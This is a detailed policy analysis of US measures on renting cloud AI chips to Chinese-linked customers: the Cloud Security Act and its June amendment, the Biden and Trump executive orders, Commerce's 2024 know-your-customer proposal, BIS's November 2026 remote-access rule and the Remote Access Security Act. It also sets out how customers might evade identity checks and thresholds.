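Although the heading mentions AI training, the duties applied to any IaaS rental. A provider would have had to tell the intelligence agencies about a Chinese citizen in Toronto who rented a cheap server for a personal website.

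The ban was much narrower. Commerce would have worked with the intelligence agencies and CISA to determine whether a customer was using the service "to develop or carry out malicious cyber-enabled activities". If so, Commerce would have had to bar that customer from the service. The draft did not set out a way for the customer to contest the finding.

The draft did not make training an AI model a ground for a ban. In the example of the Singapore company with a Shenzhen parent, the provider would have verified and reported the company, but the company could have kept renting its 1,000 chips unless it was using them for something like a hacking tool. The government would have learned about Chinese customers, but the draft would not have closed the gap that its sponsor complained of.

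Commerce would also have reported to Congress within a year, and then annually for five years, on how customers used these services, what percentage were specified foreign entities, and what percentage of those had malicious intent. A briefing on the law's effectiveness was to follow the last report. These figures would have been useful because the big American providers refused to give Zakaria a similar figure. But the draft counted customers, not computing power, so ByteDance with thousands of chips would have counted the same as one person with a small server.

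A separate report, from Commerce and CISA jointly, would have examined whether a "pre-screening mechanism" could stop malicious customers before they opened an account.

The text still had drafting problems. It assigned the work to an "Under Secretary for Industry and Commerce", an office that does not exist; the head of BIS is the Under Secretary for Industry and Security. It also required providers to give customer records to government agencies without amending the Stored Communications Act. A court would probably have let the newer, more specific requirement override that privacy law, but providers would have had good reason to ask for clearer wording. Gottheimer's June amendment addresses the privacy law and drops the duty to verify.

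### The executive orders of 2021 and 2023

The draft's focus on cyberattacks came from an older policy. On 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, Trump signed *Executive Order 13984* (Trump, 2021), which directed Commerce to propose identity checks for foreign customers of American IaaS providers. The order, which does not mention AI, was aimed at hackers who rent an American server, attack from it, and move to another before investigators can obtain the records.

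Providers were to record each foreign customer's name, address, national identification number, means of payment, email address and telephone number, and the IP address and time of each login. Commerce could also restrict accounts for particular foreigners, or for everyone in a foreign country from which many people misused American services. It first had to consider the harm to American providers and legitimate business. The January draft kept the idea of a ban but limited it to individual customers and made it mandatory once Commerce reached a finding.

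The liability protection in Gottheimer's bill also has a precedent in the 2021 order. Trump asked the attorney general and the secretary of homeland security to recommend ways to encourage providers to share information with the government voluntarily, including "liability protections beyond those in existing law". He treated identity checks and protection for voluntary reports as parts of one policy. The January draft contained only the checks, and the June amendment contains only the protection.

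Researchers then adapted identity checks to AI. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed checks on customers who rent very large amounts of computing power. A high threshold would spare most customers and let the government act against particular users instead of restricting a whole country's chip purchases. Heim and colleagues developed the idea in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), describing how providers could keep records, verify customers' claims and enforce rules. They noted that a provider can learn a good deal from how many chips a customer uses and for how long, without reading the customer's data.

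President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, told the Commerce Department to require American cloud providers to report whenever a foreigner used their services to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. It also extended identity checks to foreign resellers, companies abroad that buy American cloud services and sell them on.

By then the aim had widened to include competition with China. ITPro's *US proposes new ‘know-your-customer’ restrictions on cloud providers* quotes Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, on denying China computing power: "what good is that if they go around that to use our cloud". The article's description of the rule closely resembles the heading of Gottheimer's draft, written two years later.

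### Commerce's proposed rule of 2024

The 2021 order gave Commerce 180 days to propose a rule. Commerce asked for preliminary comments in September 2021, received 21, and did not publish its proposal until January 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have required each provider to write and follow a "customer identification program".

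The provider would collect a name, address, means and source of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and internet addresses from every customer. It would use this information to decide which customers were foreign, and then verify those customers' identities. Commerce left the method to the provider, which could use documents, other evidence or both, as long as it formed a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. The provider's program would have to set out when it would refuse, monitor or close the account of a customer it could not verify. Providers would keep the records for two years after the customer last used or closed the account.

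If the customer was a company, the provider also had to identify its "beneficial owners", meaning any individual who exercised substantial control over it or owned at least 25%. This test works well for a small front company with one hidden owner but less well for a subsidiary of a large corporation. No individual owns 25% of Tencent, for example, so a check on a Tencent subsidiary might produce only the names of a few managers. The provider would still have to work out that Tencent was the parent.

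The proposal treated American resellers as providers, so they would have had to run checks themselves. American providers would also have had to make their foreign resellers run checks, and to end the relationship within 30 days if a reseller failed to. Foreign subsidiaries of American providers were exempt, so the proposal would not have covered some data centers abroad.

The proposal would also have required providers to report training runs for large AI models and identify the foreign customer. Failing to report a run would have been a violation if the provider knew "or should know" about it, and the proposal defined knowledge to include deliberately avoiding the facts. The Cloud Security Act has no equivalent, so a provider would risk no penalty under it for choosing not to learn about its customers.

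| | 2024 proposed rule | January draft | June amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providers must verify foreign customers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Who receives reports | Commerce | Intelligence agencies and CISA | Commerce |
| What triggers a report | Training of certain large AI models | A link to a specified foreign entity | The provider's choice, within the exceptions |
| Ban on malicious customers | Allowed | Required | None |
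| Checks by resellers | Required | Not mentioned | None |

The comment period closed on 29 April 2024. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in an archive of AI laws and policies, listed the rule in 2025 as proposed but not enacted, and there is no sign that Commerce has adopted it since. In January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's order, which had told Commerce to require the training reports and the reseller checks. He did not revoke his own 2021 order, so Commerce could still finish the rule on basic identity checks without a new law.

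### Objections and replies

Opponents of the 2024 rule doubted that it would catch its intended targets. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS*, by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank in Washington, is the fullest statement of this view. ITIF argued that the customers the government most wants to find are also the most likely to lie, while honest foreign customers would bear the inconvenience or move to a provider elsewhere.

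Some commenters had said the same in 2021. Commerce acknowledged the point but did not fully answer it. Its provisions on hidden owners and resellers do, however, address two common ways of evading a check. It also refused to exempt small providers, because attackers could then use them instead.

ITIF's second objection was that a Chinese customer could avoid a check applied only to foreigners by claiming to be a US company, so providers would have to verify everyone. Commerce had no solution and asked commenters whether the basic information would be enough to tell foreign customers from American ones. Card details and login addresses would expose careless customers, but not a Chinese company that had set up an American subsidiary.

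The rule's cost was also in dispute. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies and cost them between about $270,000 and $172 million a year in total. It assumed that checking a new account would take 20 minutes and cost about $39, and that each company would open between 100 and 1,000 accounts a year that needed checking. That range looks low for the largest providers. One that opened 100,000 such accounts would spend $3.9 million a year on these checks alone, a small sum for Amazon or Microsoft. Twenty minutes also seems too short to trace a company's owners through foreign registries. ITIF expected providers to check many documents by hand, in several languages, and warned that new customers would face long delays.

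Commerce made some concessions on privacy and cost. It dropped the national identification numbers that the 2021 order had asked for, let small resellers adopt a larger provider's program, and offered exemptions to providers with good security practices. ITIF considered the exemptions too uncertain because Commerce could withdraw them. It wanted a broad exemption for responsible companies, with extra duties only for careless ones. It also warned that hackers would target the stored identity documents and that European governments would use the rule as a reason to avoid American clouds. Commerce argued that foreign privacy laws either did not protect the information it wanted or had exemptions that covered the rule.

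Officials had compared the scheme to the rules that require banks to verify customers and report suspicious transactions. ITIF replied that a bank sees the transactions it reports, while a cloud company generally does not see what its customer is computing. Banks also have a legal safe harbor for their reports, which cloud companies lack. The Cloud Security Act would partly provide one, and ITIF wanted clearer legal frameworks for sharing information with the government. Its objections therefore apply much more to the January draft than to the bill that replaced it.

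Even supporters of identity checks disagreed about the training reports. Feldgoise and Dohmen, of CSET, called the identity-check requirement an important step "despite its limitations". But they advised Commerce to postpone the training reports until allies adopted matching rules, because AI developers could otherwise switch to foreign providers. The i2Coalition, a trade group for hosting and cloud companies, asked in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) that providers be allowed to rely on customers' own certifications about their models. This would cost providers little, and they could cancel a customer's contract over a false certification, but a dishonest customer would still sign one.

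### How customers could evade the checks

Identity checks work better on large rentals than on small ones. A hacker may need only a single server for a week and can pay for it with a stolen credit card. Renting the 1,000 H100s in the Virginia example costs about $2.2 million a month, which a stolen card could not cover for long. Large-scale AI training therefore requires a customer with substantial funds, a bank account and usually a negotiated contract, all of which the provider can check. ITIF's examples of stolen payment details and purchased accounts are more persuasive for cyberattacks, the policy's original target, than for the rentals that worry Gottheimer and Moolenaar.

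Shell companies are the more serious problem for AI chips. A Chinese company can set up a firm in Singapore with a local director, genuine registration papers and its own bank account, and that firm would pass a document check. Jeff Watkins, a technology executive quoted by ITPro, predicted that Chinese users would set up "umbrella companies" inside the United States. The 2024 rule would have required no verification of those companies unless the provider learned of a foreign owner.

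Checking documents is not enough to catch such a firm. Reporters visited Megaspeed's office and found it nearly empty, and a provider could ask why a company with three employees and no products needs thousands of chips. The intelligence agencies might also recognize a director's name that means nothing to the provider. This is the best argument for sending them the results, as the January draft proposed, but it does not justify sending them the names of people who rent ordinary web servers.

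A reseller can hide the real customer even when its own identity is genuine. When Shenzhen University bought Amazon computing time through Yunda Technology, a check by Amazon would have identified Yunda. The January draft would have required Amazon to report Yunda as a Chinese company, but it did not require Yunda to name the university. The 2024 rule would have required Yunda to verify its own customers and Amazon to make sure that it did, but this works only if a reseller discloses that it is one.

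Customers can also divide their work to stay below a reporting threshold. Biden's order provisionally set the threshold for training reports at 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) on a very large cluster. An H100 running at 40% of its 16-bit speed would need about 70 million hours to perform that many operations, which would cost some $210 million at $3 an hour. The Singapore company's 1,000 chips would take eight years. A threshold that high exempts almost all customers, as Egan and Heim intended, but it also misses many rentals of concern.

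Splitting a training run between several providers at the same time is difficult because the chips must constantly exchange data. It is much easier for the customer to use the providers in sequence, training for a month with one, saving the model, and resuming with another. For a model with a trillion parameters, the saved files might come to 14 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit connection can move in about three hours. Each provider would see only part of the run, so only an agency that received reports from all of them could add up the total. Those reports would have to cover runs below the threshold, since each provider's part could fall under it.

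### Current practice

Providers told Commerce in 2021 that they collected no standard set of customer information but normally required an email address and a means of payment. Large providers also check customers' names against the Treasury's sanctions list, because American companies may not serve anyone on it. Most Chinese technology companies are not on that list. Providers generally say they do not monitor what customers run.

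When BIS withdrew the Biden administration's global chip rule in May 2025, it issued guidance for companies that handle advanced chips. According to the compliance company Kharon, BIS expects these companies to look for hidden Chinese ownership and to verify what buyers say about the end user. The November rule goes further and requires some overseas data centers to identify their users. Neither the guidance nor the rule creates a general duty to verify everyone who rents chips located in the United States.

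Mandatory identity checks would add the least in the largest known cases, where the provider already knows who the customer is. Oracle knows that it rents a cluster to ByteDance, and Nscale negotiated its lease with Tencent. Checks would help more with small and medium-sized customers whose owners are hard to identify, and could give providers the suspicions that a voluntary reporting law depends on. But a rule for American providers would not have covered five of the seven documented deals. As Feldgoise and Dohmen pointed out in 2024, foreign providers were outside the proposal's jurisdiction, and Washington's main leverage over them is their need to buy American chips.

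## The Commerce Department's rule on remote access

BIS used that leverage on 16 November 2026, less than five months after Gottheimer introduced the Cloud Security Act. Its rule requires a US license for chips in overseas data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, even if the data center's owner is not American. The rule does not cover ordinary rentals of chips inside the United States or require anyone to report a suspicious customer.

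### The guidance of May 2026

BIS had already restricted chip exports to Chinese companies' own data centers abroad. Since 17 November 2023, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a "Country Group D:5" country. Group D:5 is BIS's list of more than 20 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS gave a Chinese-headquartered cloud provider operating outside China as an example of a company the rule covers.

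Exporters later doubted that this requirement still applied. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, and moved the headquarters requirement for the most powerful chips into it. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.

In BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, the bureau confirmed that the headquarters requirement had survived because it was older than the AI Diffusion Rule. Crowell & Moring (2026) advised exporters to trace who ultimately owned their customers, and to consider disclosing any past sales that had needed a license. Beijing criticized the guidance, but lawyers considered it more a clarification than a new restriction, according to Liu (2026), in *What does Washington’s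 latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*

The guidance covered receiving chips but not using them over a network. ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary would have needed a license to receive B200s in Norway, but it could rent them from Nscale, a British company. BIS also told "bona fide operators" of data centers that they could keep using the chips they had "until further notice". Holland & Knight (2026) pointed out that BIS did not define "bona fide operators".

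### How the rule applies to a rental

BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the November rule. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". Tang reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had just accused Commerce of acting too late on Megaspeed. BIS issued the rule, so its unusual authorship probably does not weaken it legally, but the officials who must interpret it did not write it.

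Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act to skip the usual advance notice and comment, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. BIS may then revise it.

BIS created an end-use control, a license requirement that depends on what someone will do with an item after receiving it. It did not declare that using a chip remotely is an export. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the rule narrows the position BIS took in its 2009 and 2014 opinions but does not entirely overturn it.

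Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a company needs a license to export or reexport advanced chips, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if it has "knowledge" that they are going to a data center that will provide a "significant volume of computing power" to or for a company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. The requirement applies whether the access is direct or indirect.

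For example, a Japanese cloud provider might order 1,000 H100s to serve Tencent. If the exporter knows about the Tencent contract, it needs a license before it ships the chips to Japan. If the provider signs the contract after the chips arrive, BIS treats the change in use as a transfer within Japan, and the provider needs the license. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if the company holding the chips had no part in the original sale. The provider also cannot avoid the rule by buying foreign-made servers that contain the chips, because BIS ruled out its usual exemption for foreign products with a small share of American content.

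BIS defines knowledge broadly, so an exporter cannot safely ignore signs that a buyer is serving Chinese companies. BIS also requires chip exporters and data centers to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for indirect Chinese ownership or control. A data center that asked no questions about a customer that was a shell company in Singapore could therefore face penalties even if none of the data center's staff knew the customer had a parent company in Shenzhen.

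BIS's headquarters test and the "specified foreign entity" definition in Gottheimer's June amendment cover overlapping but different sets of customers. A Singapore company with a Shenzhen parent meets both. A Chinese citizen in Toronto who rents chips personally meets only the amendment's definition. A Libyan company would normally meet only the headquarters test, because Libya is in Group D:5 but is not one of the amendment's four countries.

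BIS will review applications case by case, with no presumption of denial. If it grants most of them, the rule will mainly give the government information about Chinese rentals. Refusing most would effectively ban large Chinese rentals.

### The threshold of 12 million TPP

A "significant volume" of computing power means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, the combined processing performance of the chips. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so a data center would exceed the limit with roughly 760 H100s. About 300 B200s would also exceed it.

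The known large rentals are far above the threshold. The smallest with a published chip count, INF Tech's cluster of about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia, is more than seven times the threshold. Shenzhen University's $28,000 Amazon account was far below it, since at $3 per chip per hour that money would rent about 13 H100s for a month.

The threshold measures how much computing power a data center supplies at once, not how much a customer uses over time, so a Chinese company could rent 750 H100s indefinitely without triggering the requirement. Running at 40% of their maximum 16-bit speed, those chips would perform about 9 × 10^24 operations in a year, roughly a tenth of the amount at which Biden's 2023 order would have required developers to report a training run. That is enough to train a capable model, but not one of the largest.

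It is less clear whether BIS counts each customer separately or adds them together. Suppose three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 300 H100s in the same data center, which exceeds the limit only if their rentals are combined. BIS's description refers to access for "an entity", which suggests separate totals. Morrison Foerster refers to "companies" and advises operators to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest, which suggests a combined total. A limit on the combined total would be harder to evade, because a Chinese group could not get under it by dividing its rental among subsidiaries.

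BIS adds up computing power across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If a provider runs 400 H100s for Alibaba in Johor and 400 in Jakarta as one system, the total of 800 exceeds the limit, but neither site would exceed it if the two worked independently. That distinction makes technical sense for training, although a customer could still use the two sites in sequence.

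The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products for shoppers or posts for social media users. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. The exemption could matter a great deal to ByteDance, whose apps depend on recommendations. It is difficult to police because the same chips can train a language model, so a provider relying on it would need a way to find out what its customer is running.

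### Existing rentals and the five countries

Data centers that already provided significant computing power to such companies before the rule's publication have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to get a license. Those that continue without one after that "face future export restrictions". This wording puts a provider's future chip supply at risk but does not plainly make the existing rental illegal. BIS may have chosen it because the provider received its chips lawfully and has not changed how it uses them, so there may be no new export or transfer for a license requirement to cover.

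The threat could still work. Nscale, for example, depends on a continued supply of Nvidia chips, so losing that supply would probably hurt it more than losing ByteDance as a customer. The threat would be weaker against a provider that did not plan to buy more American chips.

BIS separately requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will use them, because it sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there, meaning that chips might be sent on to forbidden buyers. Commerce can add other countries, and it threatened governments that tolerate evasion with measures such as import restrictions or tighter chip licensing.

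Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement if someone files the required reports, which Stan says are monthly. The exemption does not cover the separate control on remote access. Oracle can therefore receive chips in Malaysia for its other customers without a license, but it needs one for new chips that will serve ByteDance's cluster in Johor. A Malaysian provider would need a license in both cases, which gives American companies an advantage over local competitors.

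According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026), two Singaporean ministries were consulting affected companies about the effect on their business. The ministries also said they did not condone using ties to Singapore to evade other countries' laws.

### Data centers inside the United States

The rule seems inconsistent about where it applies. Its summary refers to "overseas data centers", but its description of the new control refers to data centers "wherever located". Johnson describes the rule as restricting chips for data centers in countries under US arms embargoes, which confuses where the data center is with where its customer is headquartered.

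The rule does not cover ordinary domestic rentals. BIS requires a license only for an export, a reexport or a transfer within a foreign country, and in each case the chip either leaves the United States or is already abroad. Nvidia therefore does not need a license under the rule to sell Amazon chips for a data center in Virginia, even if Amazon then rents them to a Chinese company. The words "wherever located" make the rule apply in Norway and Japan as well as Malaysia, but they do not extend it to chips that stay in the United States.

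Linked data centers could be a partial exception. If an American provider ran clusters in Virginia and Johor as a single system, BIS might count the Virginia chips toward the 12 million limit when deciding whether the chips in Johor needed a license. The license would still cover only the Johor chips.

The Singapore company that rents 1,000 H100s in Virginia is therefore outside the rule, even though its cluster has a TPP of about 15.8 million. If the same provider offered the same chips in Malaysia, it would need a license. The United States is thus where a Chinese company can rent a large number of American chips with the fewest export restrictions. Moolenaar had warned about this kind of access when he announced the bill.

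He nevertheless welcomed the rule. In his committee's press release, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026), he called it "an important step" against loopholes that China had exploited for years. He did not mention the Cloud Security Act or rentals inside the United States.

### What the rule requires companies to tell BIS

BIS would learn about Chinese customers mainly through license applications. An application would almost certainly have to name the customer, since the license requirement depends on where the customer is headquartered. BIS would also need to know roughly how much computing power the customer was renting, and probably what for.

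Morrison Foerster explains that the company exporting or transferring the chips files the reports for the five-country exemption. The reports concern shipments to American-headquartered companies, and neither Morrison Foerster nor Stan describes them as covering the people who later rent the chips.

The due diligence duty requires providers to learn more about their customers, but BIS does not necessarily receive that information. Tang reports that overseas data centers serving companies in countries such as China must identify their end users. But a provider that identifies a Chinese customer can avoid having to apply for a license by turning the customer away or keeping its rental below the threshold. BIS would then not learn about the customer, which could try another provider.

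This duty resembles the identity checks in the January draft. Under that draft, the results would have gone to the intelligence agencies, but under the November rule they stay with the provider unless the provider seeks a license.

### Whether the rule would activate the bill's exceptions

The June amendment would let a provider disclose customer records where export regulations required it or the Export Control Reform Act authorized it. The November rule creates a case in which this exception would apply. The table shows how the exception would work, on a literal reading of the amendment, for an American provider renting to the Singapore company with a Shenzhen parent.

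| Rental | License needed under the November rule? | Could the provider send BIS customer records under the bill? |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s in Malaysia | Yes | Yes, if the license application requires them |
| 500 H100s in Malaysia | No | Probably not |
| 1,000 H100s in Malaysia, for an online shop's recommendations | No | Probably not |
| 1,000 H100s in Virginia | No | Probably not |

Even in the first case, a customer could argue that the regulations did not "require" the disclosure, because the provider could have refused the rental instead of applying for a license. Accepting that argument would leave the exception with almost no use, since a company can avoid nearly any licensing duty by giving up the transaction. A court would more likely ask whether the provider had to disclose the records to carry out the rental lawfully.

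But the bill would add little to an ordinary application, because the Stored Communications Act already permits disclosure with the customer's consent, and the customer would normally give it. A company that wants 1,000 chips in Malaysia has a strong reason to let the provider identify it to BIS.

The bill would help more when the customer has lied. Suppose the provider discovers that the company renting 1,000 H100s in Malaysia concealed its Shenzhen parent. The provider may have violated the rule unknowingly, and its lawyers may want to tell BIS before BIS finds out. Companies that report themselves through BIS's voluntary self-disclosure procedure can usually expect a lighter penalty. For the disclosure to be useful, the provider would have to name the customer, who is unlikely to consent.

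Under current law, the provider would have to argue that naming the customer was "necessarily incident" to protecting its own rights. The bill would give it a better argument, that the disclosure was "authorized". Self-disclosure is voluntary, so it is not "required", but BIS's regulations under the Export Control Reform Act provide for it, so a court could well agree. That argument would cover billing records and ownership documents but not the customer's training data, because the exception for contents lacks the word "authorized".

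The recommender exemption is the most likely source of a dispute over disclosing contents. BIS might doubt that a customer was running a recommender system and ask for proof, and the best proof could be the customer's program or data. The bill's exception for contents would let the provider hand over this material only if a regulation required the provider to submit it. Otherwise, BIS would need the customer's consent or the usual legal process.

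The rule's due diligence duty also makes up for one of the bill's weaknesses abroad, which is that the bill gives providers no reason to investigate their customers. A provider that investigates will more often have something to report, so the two measures would work reasonably well together for large rentals from American providers overseas.

Neither does much about large rentals in the United States, where BIS's authority is doubtful unless Congress passes the Remote Access Security Act.

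### BIS's account of past rentals

The rule may also affect rentals that predate it. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS made "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data center projects that gave Chinese-headquartered companies remote access. If BIS believes some of these projects already needed licenses, providers could face penalties for deals they thought were lawful.

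BIS could base such a claim on the 2023 headquarters requirement, which covers chips shipped "for" a Chinese-headquartered company. If a provider ordered thousands of chips to fill a cluster for a single Chinese tenant, the chips were arguably for that tenant, even though the provider owned them. This argument is strongest for a dedicated cluster the tenant reserved before the chips shipped, and weak for a public cloud, where a provider buys chips for whoever wants to rent them.

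Providers have a good answer in BIS's opinions, which treated computing capacity as a service outside the export regulations. BIS also helped the providers when it explained the rule by describing the control as "a logical extension of existing controls". An extension would have been unnecessary if the existing controls already covered these rentals.

BIS would have a much stronger case against a provider that secretly acted for a Chinese company or sent chips on to China. Either could have been unlawful under the older rules, regardless of BIS's current view of rental in general.

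The uncertainty gives providers a reason to be careful about what they tell the government. A provider applying to continue an existing rental must tell BIS when the rental began and how large it is. A provider worried about penalties for past conduct might prefer to end the contract before February, in which case BIS would not get that information.

### Whether to restrict rentals at all

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (Kurland, 2026) two days after BIS filed the rule. The paper examines the rule's implications for industry and for competition with China. These interests can conflict because Chinese customers bring American-controlled clouds revenue and influence, but also gain computing power that Washington has tried to deny them.

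BIS argues for restrictions because large amounts of computing power enable uses of advanced AI that could threaten the United States, such as more effective weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. The American Action Forum, a policy institute, adds that China has advantages in data, manufacturing and trained people, but that computing power is one of the few inputs that are both scarce and open to supply-chain controls. If rented chips provide over a third of China's computing power, as Zakaria estimates, controls that ignore them miss a large part of the supply.

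The main argument against pushing Chinese customers out is that the United States has more control over them while they rent chips. A provider can cut off a customer in minutes and has records that investigators can demand, whereas a company that owns its chips can keep using them after relations deteriorate. The American Action Forum observes that US companies' large share of the world's computing power gives them significant influence over the infrastructure behind advanced AI, and some of that influence depends on foreigners continuing to use it.

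This argument is stronger for Oracle than for Nscale, because American investigators can more easily compel an American company to produce records. It also depends on someone monitoring tenants, and providers generally say they do not. A tenant that is cut off after it has finished training still keeps the model.

Opponents of the 2024 identity-check rule warned that customers would move to foreign providers. That objection is much weaker against the November rule, because the license requirement applies to the chips even when a foreign provider runs them. A Chinese company that leaves Oracle for a Japanese provider will face the same requirement if it wants more than 12 million TPP. It could still get around the requirement by splitting its work among providers, hiding its ownership or switching to Chinese chips.

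Chinese chips are probably the most important of these alternatives. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are shifting money to Chinese suppliers, which could help those suppliers improve. In the short run, however, China can replace the lost computing power only as fast as its factories can make chips. So the restriction is likely to hurt Chinese developers most in the next few years and become less effective as domestic production grows.

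In a Carnegie Endowment study written before the rule, Tan concluded that the viability of cloud controls would depend partly on their scope and on how technically robust their enforcement was. The November rule covers a broad geographic area but excludes American data centers, and its enforcement depends heavily on providers identifying their customers correctly. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites to be key issues for industry in the comment period.

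Case-by-case licensing would allow a compromise in which BIS could approve commercial rentals if the provider keeps detailed records, reports changes in use and cuts off the customer on request. That would preserve some of the influence that comes from renting and give BIS the information that opponents of a ban say the United States would lose. The Cloud Security Act suits this approach better than a policy of refusing licenses, because providers can report only on current or recent customers.

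## The bill and its rivals in Congress

The Cloud Security Act has made no visible progress since the House sent it to the Judiciary Committee on 30 June 2026. Three weeks later, the House passed its annual defense bill without Gottheimer's June amendment, which had the same purpose. Bills to regulate cloud rentals directly have advanced further. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January, and in early December congressional leaders planned to put language on remote access into the final defense bill.

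### The June amendment

The National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, sets military policy and spending limits. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), so members try to attach proposals that might not pass alone. Gottheimer and Moolenaar submitted theirs as amendment 751 to H.R. 8800, the House version for fiscal 2027. The list of proposed amendments in *H.R. 8800* (House Rules Committee Democrats, 2026) describes the amendment as creating exceptions for disclosures of contents and customer records to the Secretary of Commerce. Gottheimer drafted it on 17 June, one day before the deadline.

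The House Rules Committee decides which amendments members may offer to a bill on the floor. For the defense bill, it proposed a "structured" rule, which allowed only the amendments printed in the committee's report. The House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* lists five amendments under Gottheimer's name. They concern arrest warrants from the International Criminal Court, smuggling on the border between Gaza and Egypt, antisemitism at military academies, and money for two education and training programs. The cloud amendment is not among them, so the committee evidently did not allow a vote on it.

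That is weak evidence of opposition to the idea, because members had submitted more than 1,300 amendments and the committee left out many of them. The committee may also have hesitated to change a privacy law through a military bill, since the Judiciary Committee handles privacy law.

The House passed the defense bill on 23 July. Gottheimer voted against it, objecting to provisions on voter eligibility and LGBTQ people that Republicans had added. His office's *Gottheimer Champions Six Amendments and Other Key Priorities* (2026) nonetheless credits him with several provisions, including a ban on Chinese monitoring technology in the military's rail cars, but does not mention the cloud amendment.

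### H.R. 9546 in the Judiciary Committee

Gottheimer introduced the Cloud Security Act while his amendment was still before the Rules Committee, giving the proposal a second route. The bill went to the Judiciary Committee because it would amend title 18 of the US Code, the federal criminal code, which contains the Stored Communications Act. The committees that handle export controls, Foreign Affairs in the House and Banking in the Senate, therefore have no formal control over the bill, although their members have shown the most interest in chips.

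There is no sign of a Judiciary Committee hearing or vote on the bill, a cosponsor besides Moolenaar, or a Senate companion bill. Five months without action is normal for a House bill, and most never leave committee. The lack of a Senate companion is a more serious weakness, because both chambers must pass the same text and no senator has publicly taken it up.

The current Congress, the 119th, ends at noon on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then expires. Gottheimer or another member would have to reintroduce the Cloud Security Act under a new number, and the House would refer it to committee again. The sponsors would lose little progress, since the bill has not had a committee or floor vote. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and will choose the committee chairs in place of Moolenaar's Republicans, so a Democratic sponsor may find it easier to get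 a hearing in the next Congress.

### What the Remote Access Security Act would do

The Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683) would add "remote access" to the activities that BIS can control under the Export Control Reform Act. BIS could then require a license for a foreigner to use a controlled chip over a network, as it now does for shipping the chip. It could also penalize violations.

Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) sets out the full definition of remote access. A foreign person must reach an item from a different location through a network connection, such as the internet or a cloud service. The item must be subject to US jurisdiction under the Export Control Reform Act, and the Secretary of Commerce must find that its use might seriously endanger American security or foreign policy.

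The bill's jurisdiction test makes it much broader than the November rule. According to Latham & Watkins, BIS generally understands the test to cover everything in the United States, American-made items anywhere, and some foreign products that contain American parts or come from American technology. An H100 in Virginia would meet the test because it is in the United States. BIS could require a license for the Singapore company that rents 1,000 chips from a Virginia data center, even though no chip crosses a border.

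The definition extends beyond chips, China and AI. It could cover a German engineer who logs in to a controlled machine in Ohio. BIS would narrow it by regulation, deciding which items, users and purposes needed a license and how to judge applications. Until then, the bill would change the bureau's powers but not the rules for any particular rental.

The definition also covers access "on a purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis". The drafters probably had careless providers in mind, although the words literally describe the state of mind of the foreigner, who is unlikely to rent a thousand chips through negligence. If BIS and the courts agreed, a provider could be liable for failing to notice what a reasonable company would have noticed. That is a stricter standard than the "knowledge" in the November rule, and it would give providers a strong reason to investigate their customers,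 whereas the Cloud Security Act gives them no reason to do so.

### The House vote and the Senate version

The House passed an earlier version, H.R. 8152, in September 2024, but it died in the Senate when that Congress ended. Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, reintroduced it in April 2025. The Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 51 to 0 that month, and the House passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026.

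Senators Dave McCormick, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, had introduced a companion bill, S. 3519, in December 2025, with Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Chris Coons as cosponsors. As of March 2026, the Senate Banking Committee had not acted on it.

The Senate text names some uses of concern, including training AI models that could help someone design or use weapons of mass destruction, and models capable of offensive cyber operations or of surveillance that undermines human rights. If these are only examples, BIS would keep most of the discretion the House bill gives it. If a court treated them as limits, BIS would have to show what a customer was training or could train, which providers generally say they do not monitor. The House text avoids this problem by leaving the choice of uses to BIS, but gives cloud companies less idea of what to expect. The 2024 version also included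 remote access to quantum computers.

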